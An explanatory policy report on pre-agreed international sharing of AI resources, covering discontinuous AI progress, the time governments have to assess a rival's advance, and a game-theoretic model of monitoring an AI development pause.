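# Pre-agreed sharing of AI resources and the time states have to assess sudden AI progress

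## The problem and the proposed remedy

Pre-agreed sharing of AI resources is a proposal in international security. States would commit, before anyone knows who will gain from an advance in AI, to give one another specified information, access or resources when the advance comes. The problem is that AI capability sometimes jumps, and a government that learns of a jump in a rival country may have to decide what it means for its own security before it has had any chance to examine the model.

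Chinese officials were in roughly that position in 2026. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity abilities, some of which the company had not deliberately trained. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a survey of Chinese reactions, reports that Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to American organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase for defensive work. Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. By August, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, officials in Beijing feared that such models could be used as offensive weapons and wanted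 to know why China could not have access for normal purposes. In September the minister of state security named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as a risk to Chinese infrastructure, as Stan (2026) reported in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*.

Without access, a government in this position must rely on the developer's announcement, other people's test results and whatever its intelligence services collect. It has to work out from these whether the model could break into its power grid or military networks, whether the rival state would use it that way, and how soon its own developers could match it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Different governments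 will therefore probably reach different conclusions, they argue, about how it affects the balance of power.

The assessment window is the time between when a government learns of an advance and the last moment its decision can still make a difference. The worry is greatest for discontinuous progress, an advance much larger than the earlier trend implied for that date.

### Models, weights, access and compute

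A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Its developer trains it on text and other data, using an enormous amount of computation to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training away the developer's safeguards, and the developer has no reliable way to take the copy back. Some companies publish their weights, which makes their models "open-weight". The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead.

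With access, a customer sends requests over a network and gets answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor the requests, filter the answers, slow the service down or end it. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries and why, adds that a government could share a model one to three generations behind the best one, or a narrow model for a single purpose such as health care. A foreign government trying to judge a threat through access would see only what the model does with its safeguards on, unless the developer agreed to lift them. If it had the weights, its own experts could find out what the model does without safeguards, but it would also have the capability it was worried about.

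Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. A state that obtained a model's weights but had little compute could run only a few copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that the American share of the AI compute installed since 2022 is 72% and the Chinese share about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

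Most of what a state might promise to share is private property. An American president who offered another government access to a model or a block of compute would need a law or contract obliging a company to deliver it. If the developer rents its chips, the law or contract may also have to bind the company that owns them.

Outsiders also know these quantities only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

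### Leaders, followers and races

The leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, currently the United States. A follower is a rival behind it, mainly China. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, with data to the end of 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Later estimates, most of them for single Chinese models, fall mostly within that range:

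- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.
- AISI looked only at cyber capabilities and found GLM-5.2, a June release from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with an American model four months older on narrow tasks and with one seven months older on long exercises.
- Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, again on cyber capabilities alone.

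The gap can close temporarily on some tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, topped a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its release. In the newest assessment, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects that the lag might reach nine months as American export controls constrain Chinese developers and US companies stop them from training on the outputs of US models.

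These figures compare only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any model that a laboratory has finished but kept to itself. A gap of seven months means that the follower is now where the leader was seven months ago. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. This could be shorter than seven months, since the follower can copy what has already worked, or longer, if the last step took compute that the follower lacks.

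Race pressure is the incentive for a state to develop AI faster, or less carefully, because another state may get there first. Talk of a race is common in Washington. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that would match capable humans at most mental work. In July 2026, while weighing new controls on AI companies, President Trump told reporters that he did not want a situation in which ["all of a sudden, we come in second to China"]. Rendall and colleagues, who collect several such statements, doubt that China is yet determined to race to AI far beyond human ability. Race pressure can still build, because it depends on what each government believes about the other.

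In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper with a formal model of technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) compare two older races to show why being first could matter so much. In a naval race, each extra ship adds less than the one before, so the rivals have less and less reason to continue. In the race for the first atomic bomb, almost having a bomb was worth very little, and the whole advantage came with success. AI development shares features of both. Each improvement brings commercial and defence benefits, and many researchers expect a tipping point at which AI becomes good enough to speed up its own improvement. A leader therefore has a reason to keep going at every stage, and a follower has reason to fear that some later step will put the leader out of reach.

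### The argument for sharing in advance

For example, two states might agree that when a developer in either country trains a model that passes a stated score on a test of hacking ability, the other state's testing body may examine it under supervision within fourteen days. Passing the score is the trigger, the event that brings the duty into force. Such access before a model's release is called early testing access. The duty could take other forms. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular technical milestones on a schedule.

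The case for such agreements rests on four premises.

1. Sudden jumps leave states less time to assess. When progress follows a trend, a government can prepare for the next model before it exists, with analysts, tests and defences in place. A jump takes that preparation away. Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as a jump, how often AI makes one, and how much time governments really have between hearing of an advance and having to act.

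2. Too little time pushes states towards haste, worst-case assumptions or attack. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's model threatens it may assume that it does. It may then rush its own programme, or consider a preventive attack, meaning force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop the rival's growth in power before it is complete. The test is whether short windows have this effect in formal models of conflict and in past crises, or whether governments that lack information mostly wait.

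3. Sharing agreed in advance gives states more time or lowers what they stand to lose. Information and early testing access would work on time, because assessment could start sooner and go faster. Use of the model, or compute, would work on the stakes: a follower that shares in the gains has less to fear from the leader's having them. The premise has to survive two questions, namely what each resource would in practice do for the state that receives it, and whether a better-supplied follower would race less or would simply be close enough to try to win.

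4. The promise would be kept when it became costly. On the day of the jump the leader would have to give a rival something valuable, perhaps against the wishes of its own military and its own companies. This is a commitment problem, a situation in which a deal would suit both sides but one side will later gain by breaking it. What decides the matter is whether inspection, penalties or the leader's own interest could hold it to its word, and how states have behaved under comparable agreements.

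The conclusion that states should make such agreements now depends on all four premises. Extra time has little value if governments would not act rashly without it, and a generous promise does not help a follower that expects the leader to break it.

States have more reason to agree to share AI resources before a sudden jump in progress than after it. Before the jump, no government knows whether its own developers or a rival's will make it, so each can accept a duty to share in return for a share of the rival's gains if the rival gets there first. This holds only to the extent that each side thinks it could be the one left behind. After the jump, the winner would only lose by sharing, and it has less need of the other side's cooperation. Stafford and Trager describe this problem for a leader that pays a follower to stay out of a race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the follower can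 no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to go on paying. A follower who foresees this will not accept the payments in the first place. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers the extreme case of a state whose AI is so strong that it could break nearly any earlier commitment with little consequence. An early promise gets both sides to sign while they still have a reason to, but leaves open whether the winner will keep it.

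This argument draws on several literatures. Writers on arms control ask which institutions could limit a dangerous technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), for example, proposes an international agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, an agreement to keep advanced chips from states without certified regulation, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. Researchers who model races, such as Stafford and Trager, study when rivals that could gain from winning would still hold back. Writers on benefit sharing ask what would persuade states to join an agreement, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats a share in AI resources as an inducement for countries that are not at the forefront.

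Few sources make the whole argument, which runs from a sudden jump in AI progress, through a short window for assessing it, to a promise that the leader keeps to its own disadvantage. Stafford and Trager come close, since in their account the leader shares discoveries and one hoped-for result is more reflection before anyone deploys a risky technology. But their follower gives up a line of research in return. In the invented agreement on hacking tests, neither side gives up any research, and each must let the other look at the model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the relative power of giver and recipient roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it, and suggests that a rival asked to stop its own most advanced work would insist on power-sharing. An agreement that only gave states more time for assessment would require much less of both sides,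 so it might need to offer less.

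## What counts as discontinuous progress

Whether jumps in AI leave states short of time depends partly on their size. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), a historical study of technologies, measures a discontinuity by how many years earlier an advance arrived than the previous trend implied.

Suppose a measure has grown by 10 points a year and then gains 60 points in one step. That equals six years of progress at the old rate. If a year has passed since the last measurement, the trend accounts for 10 of the 60 points, and the advance is five years early.

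AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if its researchers judge that the new point clearly departs from a well-formed trend. The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years across 38 trends, and these came from 63 events. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so discontinuities are probably rarer in technology in general.

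Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles are among the ten. The first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in the energy that a given weight of explosive releases. The first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957, represented about 500 years of progress in the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic. It cut the journey from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

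The size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures and which curve one fits to past progress. Nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance when measured by the cost of producing an explosion. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate was itself rising, along a curve that approaches vertical. The same problem arises with AI, where analysts disagree about whether the trend itself is bending upwards.

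The study covered two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and error rates in image recognition, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. Grace did notice a chess program that was four years ahead of trend in 2008. But the ten-year threshold suits historical research. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so an American advance of four years would be nearly seven times the usual gap, yet AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity.

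### Four kinds of event

People use the word "jump" for at least four different things, and a government can be caught out by any of them.

Nuclear weapons were a break in capability, meaning that the new technology did something no improvement of the old one would have achieved. Chemical explosives had improved roughly fourfold in a thousand years, but the first atomic bombs were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as chemical explosives. Grace points to a newly discovered physical process, a sharp increase in spending and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. An official who had followed explosives closely could not have predicted the jump from the trend.

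Growth can also be smooth but so fast that it outpaces the forecasts of people who know the trend well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes a January forecast that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. METR soon estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months after that model. The estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but by early March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

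A third possibility is sudden disclosure, when a developer makes progress gradually and outsiders learn of it all at once. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it did not release. The public learned about them on 5 November from a METR report, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A government that tested only public models would have learned of several months of progress in one day, even though progress inside the company had been gradual.

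Finally, a technology that improves smoothly can cross a threshold and gain new uses. Aircraft became steadily faster after 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because no aircraft could fly that far. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks the ballistic missile was similar and that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump, but a navy ministry that watched only ships would still have been surprised.

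Real events often combine these. The atomic bomb was both a break in capability and a disclosure, since a wartime enemy of the United States saw the weapon only after years of secret work. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks physics alone does not explain the suddenness, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was part of the achievement. In a sharing agreement, a duty to report unreleased models would deal with late disclosure, but would do much less about a threshold that even the developer had not noticed.

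### How fast AI is improving

METR researchers reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

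The trend seems to have steepened around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, with a one-off jump when these models appeared in 2024 and progress two to three times as fast afterwards. AI Impacts' historical data show a similar pattern. Fifteen of its trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a state that sees a sudden jump in a rival's AI should expect more fast progress.

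Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these measurements badly exaggerate AI's ability to do real work. Using the companies' own data, Naam calculates that AI can complete research tasks with 80% success only if they would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts based on METR's measurements imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the forecasts.

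METR accepts part of this criticism. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI does worse on messy ones. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

The clean tasks are probably more relevant to a security ministry. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and an attacker who fails can often try again, so a 50% success rate would be enough for an attacker even though it would be poor for an accountant.

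### When AI does the research

The most worrying prospect is that AI will speed up AI research, making later progress faster still. The best evidence that this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported, but said this share was uncertain.

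In AI Impacts' units, 1.9 years of progress in one year puts Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its old trend. That is less than a tenth of what AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity, but longer than the average Chinese lag.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Part of the speed-up may therefore be Anthropic catching up with competitors. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Outsiders, including foreign governments, therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case.

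A separate calculation supports the same conclusion. Anthropic said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic assumptions this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

Whether such a speed-up would feed on itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Call r the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research effort ever put into it. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the supply of chips is fixed, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

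- If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about eight and a half, and the one after that six.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- If r is a half, the second doubling takes 24 months and the third 48, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the work.

Growth accelerates only if r is above 1, meaning that better AI adds to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. Even then, software on a fixed number of chips cannot improve for ever, and experiments that need a lot of computing may slow progress before it reaches that limit.

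Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a model of this kind in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that fully automating AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. The second outcome would pass AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity or come very close to it. These estimates rest on judgements about parameters that nobody has measured well, especially r.

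METR's staff looked for bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration within the next 12 months and found no significant ones. But they were not confident in their view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as they learned more (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Forecasts have still moved a long way. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published an update, quoted at length in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. All its forecasters now think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected this around 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, so the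 forecast and the report are not independent evidence. Thezvi puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 somewhat below half.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a hard case

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Chinese officials in 2026, is hard to classify, because different measurements give different answers.

Mythos Preview's progress in cybersecurity looks discontinuous. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. AISI, the British institute, tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22, but Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. An intruder who gets halfway into a network has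 usually gained little, so a moderate increase in skill made a new use possible.

On broader measures the model is much closer to the trend. METR added it to its chart in May 2026 but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If we take 16 hours as a rough figure, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times in the four and a half months after the best model of November 2025, which had a horizon of five hours. That is roughly seven months ahead of trend if horizons double every seven months, and about six weeks ahead if they double every 3.6 months. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the chart covers only software tasks at 50% success. He adds that the model was not far off trend on Epoch AI's general index.

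Later data have not settled the question. Thezvi concedes that one can argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the points quite well. With so few points, several other curves probably would too.

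Some of the cyber abilities may also have been less new than they looked. The security company AISLE gave eight small, cheap models the stretch of code containing an old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of the discoveries Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time. If detecting a flaw in code already singled out were the whole task, the capability would have been available to anyone for some time, and Anthropic's announcement would only have drawn attention to it.

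The test covered only part of the task, because AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code. Mythos Preview had to find that code in a very large program and then build a working attack. A model that flagged all code as flawed would also have passed the test. The result does show that the ability to spot a flaw was not scarce, and that a patient attacker who searched piece by piece with a small model could have made some progress.

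Mythos Preview most plausibly combined steep but fairly regular growth with the crossing of a threshold, where a model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. The announcement revealed both at once. A foreign ministry without access could not have told this apart from a true break. The difference matters because its country's developers might need years to catch up after a break, but months if the leader has crossed a threshold on a trend that everyone is following.

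### The objection that progress is continuous

There is fairly good evidence that AI progress is continuous. AI Impacts found no large jump in its two AI trends, Mythos Preview was near the trend on general measures, and even doubling Anthropic's pace amounts to less than a year's gain. This could be an argument against worrying about sudden jumps, because a government that can see the trend can prepare for the next advance.

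But progress can be smooth and still be too fast for states to assess in time. Suppose a ministry takes nine months to commission an assessment of a new model, carry it out and agree on a response. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, it would by then be about 2.4 times as long as that of the model the ministry assessed. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would have doubled two and a half times and be about 5.7 times as long. In both cases the ministry's conclusions would be out of date even though it had done nothing wrong.

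METR has had this problem itself, even though its main work is measuring AI. It needs at least one to two weeks to test a single model. By May 2026 the best model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and by November METR was using harder ones. Few governments could replace their tests that quickly.

Extrapolation also fails when the slope changes. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and an official who trusted the seven-month doubling trend would have expected about seven hours by November 2026. METR's figure is 27 hours, nearly four times that, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. The official would not have seen a break in the trend on any particular day.

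The objection is right that continuous progress gives states a chance to agree in advance what they will do when models reach a given level, because they can see roughly which levels come next. A discontinuous jump might skip the chosen level or appear in an ability nobody had thought to test. Even with continuous progress, such an agreement would have to work much faster than ordinary diplomacy, because at the present rate the next doubling is less than four months away.

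## How long states have to assess and respond

How fast a government must work depends on the steps needed to respond to an AI advance. It has to learn that the advance exists, test the model or collect other people's test results, judge what the results mean for its security, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. In 1989, American officials working out how to verify START, a planned treaty with the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear arms, faced a similar problem. Their assessment, which the economist Gan cites in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), treated collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

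Suppose a rival's developer finishes training a model on day 0, and the rival could use it to break into foreign power grids from day 180, once its agencies have built the tools and chosen the targets. A ministry in the other country learns of the model on day 90. It needs 30 days to test what it can, 15 days to judge the results and decide, and 30 days to carry out the decision, for example by patching the grid's control systems. It finishes on day 165, 15 days before the rival could attack.

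The assessment window in this case is 60 days. It opens on day 90, when the ministry learns of the model, and closes on day 150, because a decision after that would take effect too late. The ministry uses 45 of the 60 days.

Now suppose the model is a bigger jump than anyone expected and the rival can use it from day 120. The last useful day for a decision is then day 90, the day the ministry first hears of the model. The time until the rival can use its advantage has fallen by a third, but the assessment window has fallen from 60 days to zero. Under its usual procedure, the ministry still finishes on day 165, now 45 days late. It could be on time only by acting at once, without testing anything.

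The ministry also doesn't know which of the two cases it is in. The tests are meant to show, among other things, how soon the rival could use the model.

These dates are invented, but a long delay before the ministry learns of the model is realistic, as Anthropic's three unreleased models showed. Judging can be slow too. China's minister of state security named Mythos Preview as a risk five months after it was announced, though officials may well have reached that view earlier. But a ministry can do some of the work in parallel, for example by preparing patches while tests are running.

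### Warning time, breakout time and the response window

Nuclear warning time is the interval between detecting a missile launch and the missile's arrival, so it cannot be longer than the flight, which took about 24 minutes for the first intercontinental missiles. The officers on duty know what a warhead does and have to establish whether the attack is real. A government may be sure that a new AI model is real and still have to find out what it can do. It probably has weeks or months for this, but it cannot calculate how much time it has, as it could for a missile tracked by radar.

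Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for one nuclear bomb if it stopped observing its limits. For Iran, enough material meant roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90%. Under a 2013 interim deal, Iran would have needed two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, a guide to the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers. The 2015 agreement raised Iran's breakout time to 12 months by restricting its enrichment capacity, enrichment level and stock of enriched uranium. Breakout time covers only making the material, and building a weapon would have taken longer.

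The negotiators could aim for a particular breakout time because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. With AI, nobody knows what test score would show that a state had a decisive advantage, or how many chips it would need to gain one.

Iran's breakout time also changed a good deal. By December 2020, after the United States had left the agreement, it was back to about three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even if everyone complied, breakout time would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 of the agreement and to less than three weeks in year 16.

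Of these ideas, the response window is closest to the assessment window. It opens when a rival starts a secret advance, whether or not anyone has noticed, and closes at the last moment when the other state can begin an effective response. If the model in the example had been a breach of an agreement, the response window would have run from day 0 to day 150. The ministry lost the first 90 days because it did not yet know about the model, and the remaining 60 were its assessment window.

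### Why a six-month lead can take a year to close

Gan tries to calculate the response window for two rivals that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Gan's model starts with how a follower makes progress.

Each month, the follower's own research adds an amount of capability that Gan calls a. The follower also learns from the leader, for instance by using its algorithms or training on its models' outputs. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. If G is the gap and δ (delta) is that share, the follower's capability grows by a + δG per month.

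If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. As it shrinks there is less left to copy, so diffusion slows down while the follower's own research continues as before. After t months, the remaining gap is

(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

where G is the gap on the day of the halt. This reaches zero after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), with u = δG/a

T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

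Suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader and has been keeping pace with a six-month lag. It is moving at 100/6, or about 16.7 points a month. If 13.3 of these points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, u is about 3.9. When the leader stops, the follower covers the first 50 points in just under four months. The last 50 take just over eight, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows and the follower's own research has to supply most of the progress. The whole catch-up takes 12 months, twice the original lag. A follower that started at the same speed but copied nothing would need only six months, because the leader's halt would not slow it down.

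The 12 months are an input to the model. Gan took this figure and the size of the US lead from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Gan then calculated what share of the follower's progress must come from copying for both estimates to be true. The share is about 80% with a six-month lead, 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

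So the formula shows the two estimates are compatible, but gives no independent reason to believe them. Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. If the true share is lower than 80%, a six-month American lead would last less than a year after a halt.

### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

Suppose both countries now agree to stop improving their AI and keep their word. The gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes both keep building data centres during the pause, doubling each country's compute every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year.

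A follower that starts to cheat after one year therefore does its own research twice as fast as a follower that cheats on the first day. Doubling a in the formula above cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. In Gan's full version, where research also speeds up during the catch-up, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months if the follower starts to cheat after one year of the pause and to 5.74 months if it starts after two.

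An inspection standard that was good enough at the start of the pause can therefore fail later. If inspectors need ten months to discover a breach, they would catch a follower that cheated at the start before it drew level. If it cheated a year into the pause, it would draw level more than a month before they found out. The leader would appear just as far ahead as before, because only the speed at which the follower could close the gap would have changed.

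### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan next asks whether two governments would agree to the monitoring that such a pause needs. Each can pause or secretly advance. Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

- 2.5 if both pause (C, for cooperation)
- 3.2 for a country that breaks out and gets no answer in time (B)
- 1.0 if both race (R)
- 0.6 for a country that waits while the other advances

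The values come from assumptions about what each government cares about. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. Control is split equally unless one side breaks out and the other does not respond. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing also costs more than pausing.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its programme no matter what the other does, so both race. Monitoring can change this if a country that discovers the other advancing responds by restarting its own programme. The threat to restart is credible here because racing is worth 1.0 to that country and waiting only 0.6.

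Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that inspectors miss the cheating for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat gets B if they miss it and R if they find it, so cheating does not pay as long as

B × e^(−mw) + R × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ C

This means mw must be at least ln[(B − R)/(C − R)], which is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, with Gan's numbers. Because this minimum applies to the product of m and w, halving the window doubles the monitoring intensity required.

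The governments also have to be willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27m for each country, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.056, using unrounded values), which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds the value of the agreement.

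| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, cooperation is worth only 0.70, less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing. Even before month 18.9, meeting both conditions makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because racing is still each government's best response if it expects the other to race.

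In this model, inspectors can deter a breach at the start of the pause with only a 32% chance of finding it in time, because a cheat who is caught loses so much. But a breach that was attempted anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. Even if both governments paid the most they were willing to, about half of such attempts would succeed. A defence ministry that wants protection and doesn't trust its rival to calculate rationally would probably find this unacceptable.

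Gan finds two changes that make the agreement last longer in the game. In the first, both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify this too. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the agreement can last until month 25.5. The second change, halving the cost of monitoring, extends it to month 31.8. The model stops applying at that point, because the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day.

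### How much weight the dates can bear

The exact number of months depends on figures Gan chose for illustration. The values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the pace of AI progress comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The general result depends less on these figures. If the gap stays fixed, compute keeps growing, and more compute speeds up research, the follower's catch-up time must fall.

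Gan tests several of the choices. If the governments believed the scenario's estimate that a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer waiting to restarting, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, starting once safety research had made a race less deadly. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.

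The follower needs protection too, because the leader could also cheat. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If this window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. The window is even shorter between rivals with equal compute.

The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. The breach matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something like an attack on a power grid. A few months of better research tools might not matter.

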